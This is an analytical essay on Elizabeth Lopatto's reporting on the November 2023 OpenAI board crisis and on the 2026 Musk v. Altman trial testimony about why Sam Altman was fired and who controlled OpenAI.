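# Elizabeth Lopatto on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

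## The five days at OpenAI and Lopatto's coverage of them

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Employees came to call those five days "the blip". The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it. People still disagreed about what the directors meant by that, and about who had really been in charge of OpenAI, in spring 2026, when many of those involved testified at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Elizabeth Lopatto, a senior reporter at the American technology site The Verge, covered that trial, and her reports from it are her main account of the blip.

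### A charity on top of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit still controlled it. This was OpenAI, Inc. (now the OpenAI Foundation), a charity with a board of directors and no shareholders. The charity owned and controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled OpenAI Global, LLC. OpenAI Global ran the business, and outsiders could hold a financial stake in it. Microsoft had a minority share. Employees and other investors held their stakes through a holding company, which was the majority owner.

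OpenAI Global was a "capped-profit" company, which meant its backers' returns were limited. Heath, The Verge's main reporter on OpenAI, put the limit at 100 times the money invested, with any profit beyond that going back to the nonprofit. At the 2026 trial, Lopatto heard lawyers read into the record how the arrangement began. In 2018 the board approved an agreement that created the first for-profit arm, and the nonprofit contributed assets in exchange for a "residual interest".

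Neither Microsoft, despite its investment, nor the staff chose the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws, dated January 2016, also let a majority of the board remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023), a newsletter issue that The Verge published a week after Altman's return, started from the bylaws and concluded that the board had been within its rights.

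Six people sat on the board on the morning of 17 November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman himself, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, strategy director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They were unpaid, according to a tax filing that Heath found a few weeks later. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman.

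Four votes were enough only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

### 17 to 22 November

The board fired Altman on a video call. Richard Lawler relayed Brockman's account in *More from Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's running stream of short signed posts. In that account, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. On the call, with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner also present, Sutskever told Altman that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Within minutes, he told Brockman on a second call that Brockman was off the board as well.

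By 12:40 p.m. in California, Fortune had published *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), which also reported that Mira Murati, until then the chief technology officer, was interim chief executive. In *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), the Daring Fireball blogger John Gruber called the board's statement "absolutely scathing" by corporate standards and noted that many people guessed a scandal lay behind it. Brockman quit the company the same day, as did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor.

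On Saturday 18 November the board was already discussing Altman's return. He wanted the directors who had fired him to resign. They wavered, and a 5 p.m. deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday he returned to the office for more talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly mediating. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, wrote that the talks seemed to have stalled over who would replace the old board.

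While Murati was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, the board was trying to replace her. According to press reports that Lawler gathered the next day, the directors offered her job to Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and to Alex Wang of Scale AI, and both declined. The directors also approached Dario Amodei, head of the rival lab Anthropic, and proposed merging the two companies. Late on Sunday 19 November they chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

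Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that threatened to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever, who had posted on Monday morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Shear, who now held Altman's post, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By Tuesday he was helping to negotiate Altman's return.

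The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November in California, already the 22nd on the East Coast. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back too, but neither regained his board seat. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Altman also accepted an outside investigation of his firing. The law firm WilmerHale completed it in March 2024, and on 8 March Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

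### Who wrote what at The Verge

The Verge broke several of these developments, mainly through Heath and Patel. Their colleagues wrote the first story on the staff letter and summarised other outlets' scoops in the stream. On 20 November the site also released two podcasts, The Verge's *Emergency podcast* (2023) and Decoder's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023). Patel, Heath and their fellow editor David Pierce spoke on both.

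| Date (2023) | Story in The Verge | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI | Jay Peters and Alex Heath |
| 18 November | OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO | Alex Heath and Nilay Patel |
| Night of 19 November | Sam Altman isn't coming back to OpenAI | Nilay Patel and Alex Heath |
| 20 November | Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft | Jacob Kastrenakes and Tom Warren |
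| 20 November | Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO | Alex Heath and Nilay Patel |
| Night of 21 November | Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI | Nilay Patel and Alex Heath |
| Late November | Sam Altman on being fired and rehired by OpenAI | Alex Heath |

Lopatto appears to have published nothing on the crisis under her own name in November 2023. *OpenAI's board needs to say something*, published on 29 November, is almost certainly Heath's, although its opinionated first-person style makes it the most likely candidate to be hers. Its writer recalls cornering D'Angelo at a conference, reports the results of an internal Meta survey and promises another issue next week, all of which fits Command Line, the newsletter that The Verge describes as Heath's.

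Lopatto's own first known contribution came on 7 December, in *OpenAI is low on Toner* (2023), a post of two short paragraphs. Toner had just given The Wall Street Journal an interview that drew notice mostly for her charge that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. Robison (2023) led with that charge in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Lopatto instead pointed out that Toner still could not give a specific reason for the firing, and joked about how much dishonesty companies put up with in their chief executives. The post contains no original reporting, but it shows where Lopatto stood at a time when the directors had explained very little.

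Lopatto came to the subject from business reporting. She spent seven years at Bloomberg News covering pharmaceuticals, biotech and science before joining The Verge in 2014 as science editor. She became deputy editor and then, as Talking Biz News reported, returned to writing as a senior reporter on money, the internet and the culture of business. Her author page at The Verge lists cryptocurrency, business, fintech "and Elon Musk for some reason". Her mid-2024 articles include *Whatever Elon wants, Tesla gets* and *Google still recommends glue for your pizza*, which is about errors in Google's AI search answers. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman over OpenAI's money and promises fell within her beat.

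### The trial

Musk helped to found OpenAI, gave it money in its early years and left its board in February 2018. He sued in February 2024, dropped the case and filed again in federal court that August. Lopatto (2026), in the live blog she kept with her colleague Hayden Field, summarised his claim that Altman and Brockman had tricked him into funding a charity and then abandoned its purpose. He wanted both men removed and OpenAI to stop operating as a public benefit corporation, the for-profit form that had replaced its capped-profit structure in October 2025. He also asked for damages of up to $150 billion, payable to OpenAI's own nonprofit. Musk now had an AI company, xAI, and OpenAI called the suit a jealous attempt to derail a competitor.

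Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk testified first, over three days. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, that Altman took the stand on 12 May to answer the accusation that he "stole a charity". By then, the jury had listened for two weeks to witnesses who described Altman as a liar, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman was winning on the stand* (2026).

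Musk's lawyers brought up the blip, which was not what he was suing over, to show that Altman could not be trusted, and the board's complaint about candour helped their case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted Toner and McCauley among several witnesses who spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The directors had mostly kept their reasons for the firing to themselves in 2023. Those reasons came out in a courtroom where Musk's side had a strong interest in making them sound as bad as possible and the other side had a strong interest in playing them down.

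On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge agreed. The Ringer (2026) suggested that his aim all along had been to embarrass a competitor through the disclosures. Because the verdict concerned only timing, the jurors did not rule on whether Altman had deceived Musk or whether the old board had been right to fire Altman. Readers have to weigh the testimony about November 2023 for themselves, and Lopatto's reports are one guide to it.

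Lopatto and Field ran a live blog from the start of the trial, made up of short signed posts. Lopatto also wrote full articles. *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, of 30 April, is about Musk's financial manager, Jared Birchall, and a $97.4 billion bid that Musk and his partners made for the nonprofit in 2025. *OpenAI's president does 'all the things,' except answer a question*, from early May, is about Brockman's evasiveness on the stand. *Closing time* covers the closing arguments of 14 May, and Gruber (2026) quoted it the same day. Later in May, Lopatto discussed the whole month with Patel on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. A better-known essay on the trial, *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*, is by Field alone, as the reading list of the San Francisco broadcaster KQED confirms.

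Lopatto's live posts need some care as a source because she wrote them before she had heard both sides. For example, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, produced an entry from Brockman's private journal, written while Musk was still on the board, that said "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Lopatto judged it probably the most solid thing Musk's team had got out so far. When OpenAI's lawyers had their turn, Brockman explained that he and Sutskever had been debating whether to push Musk off the board while Musk was trying to fold them all into Tesla. Lopatto then wrote that the same entry now read "really differently", so quoting only her first post would misrepresent her view.

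She is also candid about her limited knowledge of the law. "I am not a lawyer so I only understood about half", she wrote of the argument over Birchall, before predicting that it would go badly for Musk. She guessed that his side had opened the way to more digging into the 2025 bid. The following week the judge struck Birchall's testimony about how Musk's group had funded it, so her forecasts of legal consequences carry little weight. She is more useful on what witnesses said and how people in the courtroom reacted, and she was hard on both camps. In *Closing time* she mocked Molo for stumbling over names and offering little evidence for Musk's legal claims, and she credited OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, with simply putting the documents in date order. The article's subheading gives "A lot of gossip" as the answer to what anyone learned from the trial.

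## Why the board fired Altman: the competing accounts and Lopatto's reading

Lopatto does not defend Altman's honesty, but she thinks dishonesty hardly sets him apart from the people around him. In her first post on the subject, in December 2023, she wrote that by the board's standard everyone running a Fortune 500 company would be looking for work. In *Closing time*, written after the last witness at the 2026 trial, she concluded that the liars in the case deserved each other and that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was "no better" than Altman.

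Lopatto was unimpressed by both Altman and the board's explanation for firing him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to Microsoft's Satya Nadella that the phrase "not consistently candid" had made the reason for the firing clear. Lopatto disagreed, because she remembered people guessing at the time what the phrase meant, and some of them wondering whether Altman had committed a crime. To her, the testimony about Altman's brief ouster mainly showed that OpenAI was unstable, and she was "very, very sick" of hearing about the episode.

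Altman gave his own version on 12 May, which Lopatto covered in the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. According to Altman, the directors told him on the call that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. He described the following days as a "fog of war". He said he was very angry and felt he was watching years of his work being destroyed. He said Microsoft would have given him plenty of money and an easier life, but he went back because he cared about "the mission and the people". He also said he felt bad "for the misunderstandings" with the board.

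Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman always told the truth. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo confronted him with the testimony of Murati and of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to fire him. He then listed others who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, and brought up a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted him to move on. Molo also accused Altman of lying earlier that day about Musk's plan to put OpenAI inside Tesla, because Altman had sounded less certain in his deposition. Altman asked to see the top of the deposition for context, Molo refused, and a juror smiled.

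That is what Lopatto saw and heard. She also thought that Altman seemed confused and hurt, that he answered insults mildly whereas Musk had fought over everything, and that Molo's lawyering was poor. The headline of her full report, *Sam Altman was winning on the stand, but it might not be enough*, adds a doubt to that favourable impression, given the hostile testimony before his. All of this concerns how Altman came across in May 2026, not whether he misled the directors in 2023. People have given four main accounts of why the directors fired him.

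### A pattern of dishonesty

According to the old board, Altman misled the directors and resisted their oversight until they could no longer do their job. In a statement published on 17 November (OpenAI, 2023), the board said his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. Adi Robertson, covering the video deposition for The Verge's live blog, reported that Toner blamed a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. Toner had given the main examples on a podcast in 2024, and sworn testimony at the trial added detail.

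One was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner said she found out about from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board knowing little, and took the episode as a sign that Altman had no interest in helping it oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis is close to Musk and has children with him, but her testimony on this point matches Toner's.

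Another was OpenAI's startup fund. The directors said Altman had not disclosed his interest in it. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. That may well explain why he held the position, but it does not explain why the directors did not know.

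Murati gave the clearest example. Altman told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Under oath, she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether that was true, Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review.

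The last example concerned Toner's own seat. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's safety work, and Altman wanted her off the board. He told Sutskever that another director had suggested she resign, but that director denied saying so. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he too had supported removing her. Since Sutskever shared Altman's objection, the remaining complaint is that Altman misreported a colleague's view to get his way.

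Sutskever made the case in a 52-page memo to Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, the three outside directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, D'Angelo most likely asked for the memo. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". At the trial he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

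The memo is weak because Sutskever had checked little of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, or Kwon about the safety review. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati later gave firsthand testimony about the safety review, since she was the person Altman had spoken to, but the Y Combinator claim remained third-hand.

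McCauley testified that employees copied Altman's lying until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) presented this as her reason for voting to remove him. Her account also fits a December 2023 Washington Post report, which Jay Peters relayed in The Verge's *Turmoil at OpenAI* stream, that senior staff had described Altman to the board as "psychologically abusive".

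### A breakdown of trust

The day after the firing, Lightcap told staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance, or with OpenAI's finances, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" in a memo that Wes Davis summarised in *Turmoil at OpenAI*. Altman's testimony about "misunderstandings" is consistent with Lightcap's account.

Several facts support this view. The rumoured crime never emerged, and within days two of Altman's main accusers, Murati and Sutskever, wanted him back. The directors also did little to find out whether he had innocent explanations. Toner acknowledged, in testimony that Lopatto reported, that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side. The board had not pulled the two men's personnel files either. However, Lightcap was not a director, and he wrote his memo while trying to calm a company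 in uproar.

The WilmerHale review gave this account its most formal support. The law firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company. It concluded that the board had the right to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

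That last finding leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale judged that the directors' statement of 17 November accurately gave their decision and their reasons. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the summary, because the board had claimed in the same statement to have followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", and he blamed the directors' inexperience.

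OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot see which of the directors' examples the firm checked or what it concluded about each. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath. The summary describes a failed relationship without settling who was at fault, since either chronic lying or a run of honest misunderstandings would destroy trust. The Murati episode favours the directors' explanation, because Murati checked what Altman told her and found that it did not match Kwon's account.

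### Safety, speed and Q*

In the first days, many reporters thought the firing came from a larger dispute over how fast OpenAI should sell its products. OpenAI had held its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, where Altman promoted consumer-style products on stage. The journalist Kara Swisher's sources called the event an "inflection moment of Altman pushing too far, too fast", according to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic on a deep split between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who wanted to move cautiously. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their reporting strongly supported the idea that this split had led to the firing.

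Sutskever encouraged this reading. The day after the firing, he told staff that it had been necessary to make sure OpenAI "builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". OpenAI was founded to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Platformer reported in *OpenAI's alignment problem* that some employees concluded the directors thought Altman was moving too fast.

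The trial produced some evidence for this. Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati texted Altman during the weekend that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with the company's mission. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, former safety researcher Rosie Campbell described a company that had turned towards products and eventually eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. Her evidence is weaker on the firing itself, because her team, which worked on preparing for AGI, survived until 2024.

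WilmerHale, however, specifically ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as reasons for the firing. Murati, who had reported the false statement about the safety review, called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Sutskever testified that lying and infighting made it harder to build safe AGI. On that view, the directors could have fired Altman without thinking any particular product dangerous, because they thought a man they could not believe should not run a company building something so powerful. This explanation fits the evidence better than a quarrel over product launches, and it makes safety one reason dishonesty mattered so much to them.

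A more dramatic account appeared on 22 November, just after Altman's return. Reuters and The Information reported on an internal model called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve simple maths problems, which some researchers saw as a step towards AGI. Reuters added that Murati had told staff that a letter about Q* helped bring about the firing. If true, this would have explained why the directors moved so suddenly, which the other accounts don't explain well. But OpenAI's spokesperson said that Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about, without confirming them. Alex Heath reported in *Turmoil at OpenAI* that a person familiar with the matter also told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing.

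Of the four accounts, the claim that an alarming discovery prompted the firing has the least evidence. An anonymous denial is weak evidence by itself, but WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development also counts against the claim. Toner and Sutskever gave other reasons when they testified, and they could have mentioned such a discovery then if it had influenced their decision.

### What the silence cost

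The directors had a better case than they made in public. In a second statement, on Sunday 19 November, they again complained of Altman's "lack of transparency" and gave no examples. *OpenAI's board needs to say something* argued that the silence had let conspiracy theories spread and was unfair to employees, investors and the two million developers who used OpenAI's technology. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* noted that by the end of the month most observers thought the board had overreached.

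The board did no better at explaining the firing to employees. Sutskever reportedly offered staff two explanations: Altman had given the same project to two people, and he had told two directors different things about an employee. Both sounded like trivial reasons to remove a chief executive. The staff who then threatened to leave had not seen the 52-page memo, and no one had told them about the safety review. Brockman testified that the directors removed him as chair in an eight-minute call and gave no reason. Even Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, said that the board "wasn't transparent" and had not followed a process people could trust.

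Several explanations for the board's silence have since emerged. The directors feared that Altman would undermine them if he had warning, which is also why Sutskever hid the memo from him. According to *OpenAI's board needs to say something*, they expected to have more time to explain their reasons, but the threat of mass resignations forced a deal. Toner's charge that a company lawyer tried to intimidate her may also help explain the silence. Once the two sides had agreed on an investigation, everyone had a reason to wait for it. Altman told Heath that it was "totally unreasonable" to expect an answer right away.

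The need for surprise ended with the call to Altman, so it cannot explain the board's silence over the rest of the weekend. Murati's position explains more. The directors could hardly publish their evidence without revealing that much of it came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive and who was not telling anyone about her part. Toner testified that Murati would not take the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she showed no interest in explaining her own role to her team. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner's remark also amounts to an admission that the directors had built their plan around Murati without making sure she would stand behind it.

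The board also had supporters. *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, published that weekend, cited sources who said some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them. Toner and McCauley later said much the same under oath, but in November 2023 the public heard it second-hand.

When Sutskever changed sides on the Monday, the board lost the man who had compiled its evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that he did so after an emotional conversation with Brockman's wife, Anna, whose wedding he had officiated. In his deposition, Sutskever instead emphasized the executives' warning that OpenAI would be destroyed, which he thought at that point could "definitely" not serve the mission. Molo suggested that he was motivated by the value of his shares, but Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing them.

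He did not retract his accusations. In 2025 he said that learning more had not changed his view on the safety review, and in 2026 he again told the court that Altman had a pattern of lying. He turned against the firing because of what it was doing to OpenAI, so his reversal gives little indication of whether the accusations were true.

### How far the testimony bears Lopatto out

The uncertainty Lopatto remembered about the board's explanation was real. Altman, Brockman and Murati all testified that the board would not explain itself. Lopatto is also right that Murati "played both sides". Murati supplied evidence against Altman, then texted him news of the board's thinking, and was the first to sign the staff letter.

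The evidence does not support calling Murati no better than Altman. Field's report describes a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati wrote in September 2022, more than a year before the firing, and apparently shared with him directly. She stood by those complaints in court. A person can think her boss is a bad manager and also think that firing him overnight will wreck the company. Murati was wrong to hide her role from her colleagues, but that is different from giving a board false information.

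Lopatto's reporting is inconsistent with Toner's testimony on one point. Lopatto wrote that the directors removed Altman "primarily" because he had not been candid about the startup fund, and listed Toner's paper, the complaints from Murati and Sutskever, and ChatGPT as further factors. Toner testified, as Robertson reported the same week, that no single act was decisive. Altman had a specific answer about the fund, so readers who take the fund as the main charge may think he has dealt with most of the case against him.

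Lopatto's scepticism about AGI also affects how she judges the directors. In her coverage of Campbell's testimony, she wrote that everyone except "AI cultists" had come to see that AGI was not possible, and that working to make it safe was therefore silly. There was no such consensus. In any case, the directors' motives depend on what they believed in 2023, and they sat on the board of an organisation whose stated purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone. Someone who finds that purpose absurd will tend to see an ordinary office quarrel, whereas the directors thought that being unable to trust Altman was unusually dangerous.

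The same objection applies to her joke about the Fortune 500. The directors were overseeing a charity, with no shareholders to step in if they failed, and they relied on Altman and his staff to tell them what the business was doing. Lying would make that job harder, however common it is at other companies. Toner, for example, complained that she had to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter. The joke is still fair as a comment on how much lying companies tolerate, and the directors invited it by giving no examples.

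## Who controlled OpenAI: the nonprofit, the staff and Microsoft

In his closing argument on 14 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to use the November 2023 board crisis against Microsoft, which Musk was suing alongside OpenAI. Lopatto could not see how it helped his case. In the live updates by Field and Lopatto (2026), she wrote that it might suggest "the nonprofit board doesn't really control the for-profit", but that the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley "kind of came off as amateurs", not least because they had fired Altman without an investigation. She has published little else on whether the nonprofit was in charge.

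*Closing time*, her full report on that day, hardly touches the question. Lopatto filled it with her favourite gossip from the trial, and her main takeaway was that "Elon Musk sucks at AI". Some of the gossip is about Musk wanting control. According to Altman, Musk wanted his children to inherit OpenAI. Greg Brockman and other engineers worked on Tesla's self-driving software while OpenAI, then a charity, was paying them.

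Lopatto's coverage is more favorable to Microsoft. Musk's lawyers attacked the company's "major decision rights", which let it approve or block some of OpenAI's transactions. Lopatto called that line of attack a "fairly stupid choice". Michael Wetter, who ran corporate development at Microsoft, testified that every limited partner had such rights. Microsoft had supplied more than 90 percent of OpenAI's initial investment without getting a majority on the board. Musk had once proposed taking 62.5 percent of a for-profit OpenAI for himself, and Lopatto concluded that Microsoft had paid more for less control than he wanted.

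She was right about the contracts. But the directors who fired Altman did not lose because of anything in a contract.

### The staff letter and the share sale

Four directors had enough votes to remove Altman, but to keep him out they also needed people willing to run OpenAI without him. They began losing those people on the first evening. Brockman testified that he expected to start a new AI company with Altman, and that the colleagues who quit with him were soon planning it.

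In a letter of 20 November, almost the whole staff joined the threat to leave. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for everyone, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised to match their pay.

Employees also had money at stake. Before the firing, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Few people expected the sale to happen after Altman's departure, but it went ahead once he returned. At the trial, the researcher Josh Achiam acknowledged that he held millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth.

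In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained the revolt by saying that of course the employees wanted Altman back, since "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She added that OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original staff into the for-profit. That left the directors with hardly anyone else whose job was to stand up for the nonprofit.

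Her point about the missing staff is stronger than her point about motive. A financial interest does not show why someone signed, and these employees had other reasons to sign. The directors had told them almost nothing, and many of them admired Altman. Mira Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and people who feared that could have signed to save the organisation as well as their shares. Signing was also a much smaller step than resigning. Nobody found out how many would have left, because the board settled first.

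### What Microsoft did

Microsoft had minutes' notice of the firing on 17 November. Satya Nadella phoned Brockman to ask if something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no, according to testimony that Lopatto reported. Nadella met the board over the weekend while mediating. When he announced late on 19 November that he was hiring Altman and Brockman, he added that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Emmett Shear, the new chief executive the board had chosen.

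So Nadella had prepared for either outcome. According to Field, he explained at the trial that he was worried that Altman and Brockman would start a competitor, and wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology".

On 20 November Nadella began asking for changes to the way OpenAI was governed, according to Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*, and remarked that "surprises are bad". He also told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Lopatto called this possibly "the most baller thing he's ever said" and reported how he explained it in court. "Below" meant computing power, "around" meant the interface through which customers' software reaches the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Nadella said he was reassuring customers that their services would survive if OpenAI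 disappeared.

Shivon Zilis, the former director close to Musk, took the same words to mean complete control and found them "terrifying". Nadella's explanation fits the setting better, since customers needed to know whether their services would keep running. But his reassurance worked only because Microsoft really could carry on for a while without OpenAI. OpenAI, meanwhile, needed Microsoft's computers to operate.

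OpenAI's need for those computers had grown quickly. A Microsoft email from January 2018, which Lopatto quoted from the cross-examination, described a 2016 deal in which OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had expected the deal to last three years, but OpenAI was using it up in half that time. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion and OpenAI was training its models on Azure. No one has produced evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut the supply during the crisis, but the directors had to plan for a future in which their main supplier also employed their former chief executive.

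Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Microsoft had handed over much of its core AI development to a partner it did not control. In a 2022 email, Nadella said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft keep the rights to the software on IBM's personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it. Nadella told the court that he was referring to securing rights to OpenAI's technology.

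### Nadella under oath

Nadella testified on Monday 11 May 2026. Until then Microsoft had tried to lie low, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Lopatto had been enjoying the company's lawyers, who asked witness after witness whether Microsoft had been present at disputed events.

Nadella said he felt it was "sort of amateur city" when the board would not give him details of why it had fired Altman. He guessed that the reason was "jealousies" or poor communication, according to The American Bazaar. He had been very worried that the staff would leave en masse, which would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". Molo pointed to a projected return of more than $92 billion on Microsoft's investment. Nadella replied that when Microsoft invested, the money could have gone to zero.

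Nadella's testimony under Molo's questioning showed that he "knows very little about the OpenAI nonprofit", Lopatto wrote. He had nonetheless put billions of dollars into the business it controlled. That suggests he had not expected the nonprofit to matter much, and it helps explain why the firing caught him so unprepared.

Nadella also testified about the choice of new directors. Microsoft put forward 14 names. None of them joined the board during the crisis, and only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined later. Nadella described the names as mere suggestions. GeekWire reported that he had objected to two other candidates but said the board was free to ignore him.

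Nadella was testifying for a defendant, so he had a strong reason to play down his influence. The outcome mostly supports his account, because if Microsoft had been picking the board, it would have got more than one of 14 names onto it, and sooner. The effect of his objections is harder to judge. The people choosing directors badly needed Microsoft's goodwill, and if they dropped a candidate because he objected, he had a veto in practice without any formal right to one.

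On 29 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board, who could follow the directors' discussions. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

Lopatto saw nothing sinister in Nadella's conduct. She wrote that she didn't know the right way to respond when a partner "appears to be rapidly imploding", and that it seemed "weird" to call it improper for him to steady OpenAI and protect his investment. This is a convincing defence of Nadella, because he answered to Microsoft's shareholders and looked after their money. It is less useful for judging what happened at OpenAI, where the directors answered to a charity's mission. Nadella could behave properly by Microsoft's standards and still make it impossible for them to carry out a decision they were entitled to make.

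### Why the directors lost

Nadella thought the directors lost because they were amateurs, and Lopatto's coverage comes closest to this view. The clearest example is their failure to secure Murati's support. In The Verge's updates by Lopatto and Roth (2026), Lopatto concluded from Toner's and McCauley's testimony that the board had received "really bad advice" from whatever lawyers it consulted. "I mean, I hope they consulted lawyers", she added. By the closing arguments, her overall impression was that "Everyone was improvising", above all during the blip.

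Some of what looked amateurish about the firing was deliberate. Toner testified that the directors took no input from Microsoft or from any other investor or customer. Nadella resented that, but OpenAI had set up its board so that investors would have no say over such a decision. If the directors had cleared the firing with Microsoft, they would have conceded that it did have a say. They could still have prepared a proper explanation for the staff without compromising the board's independence.

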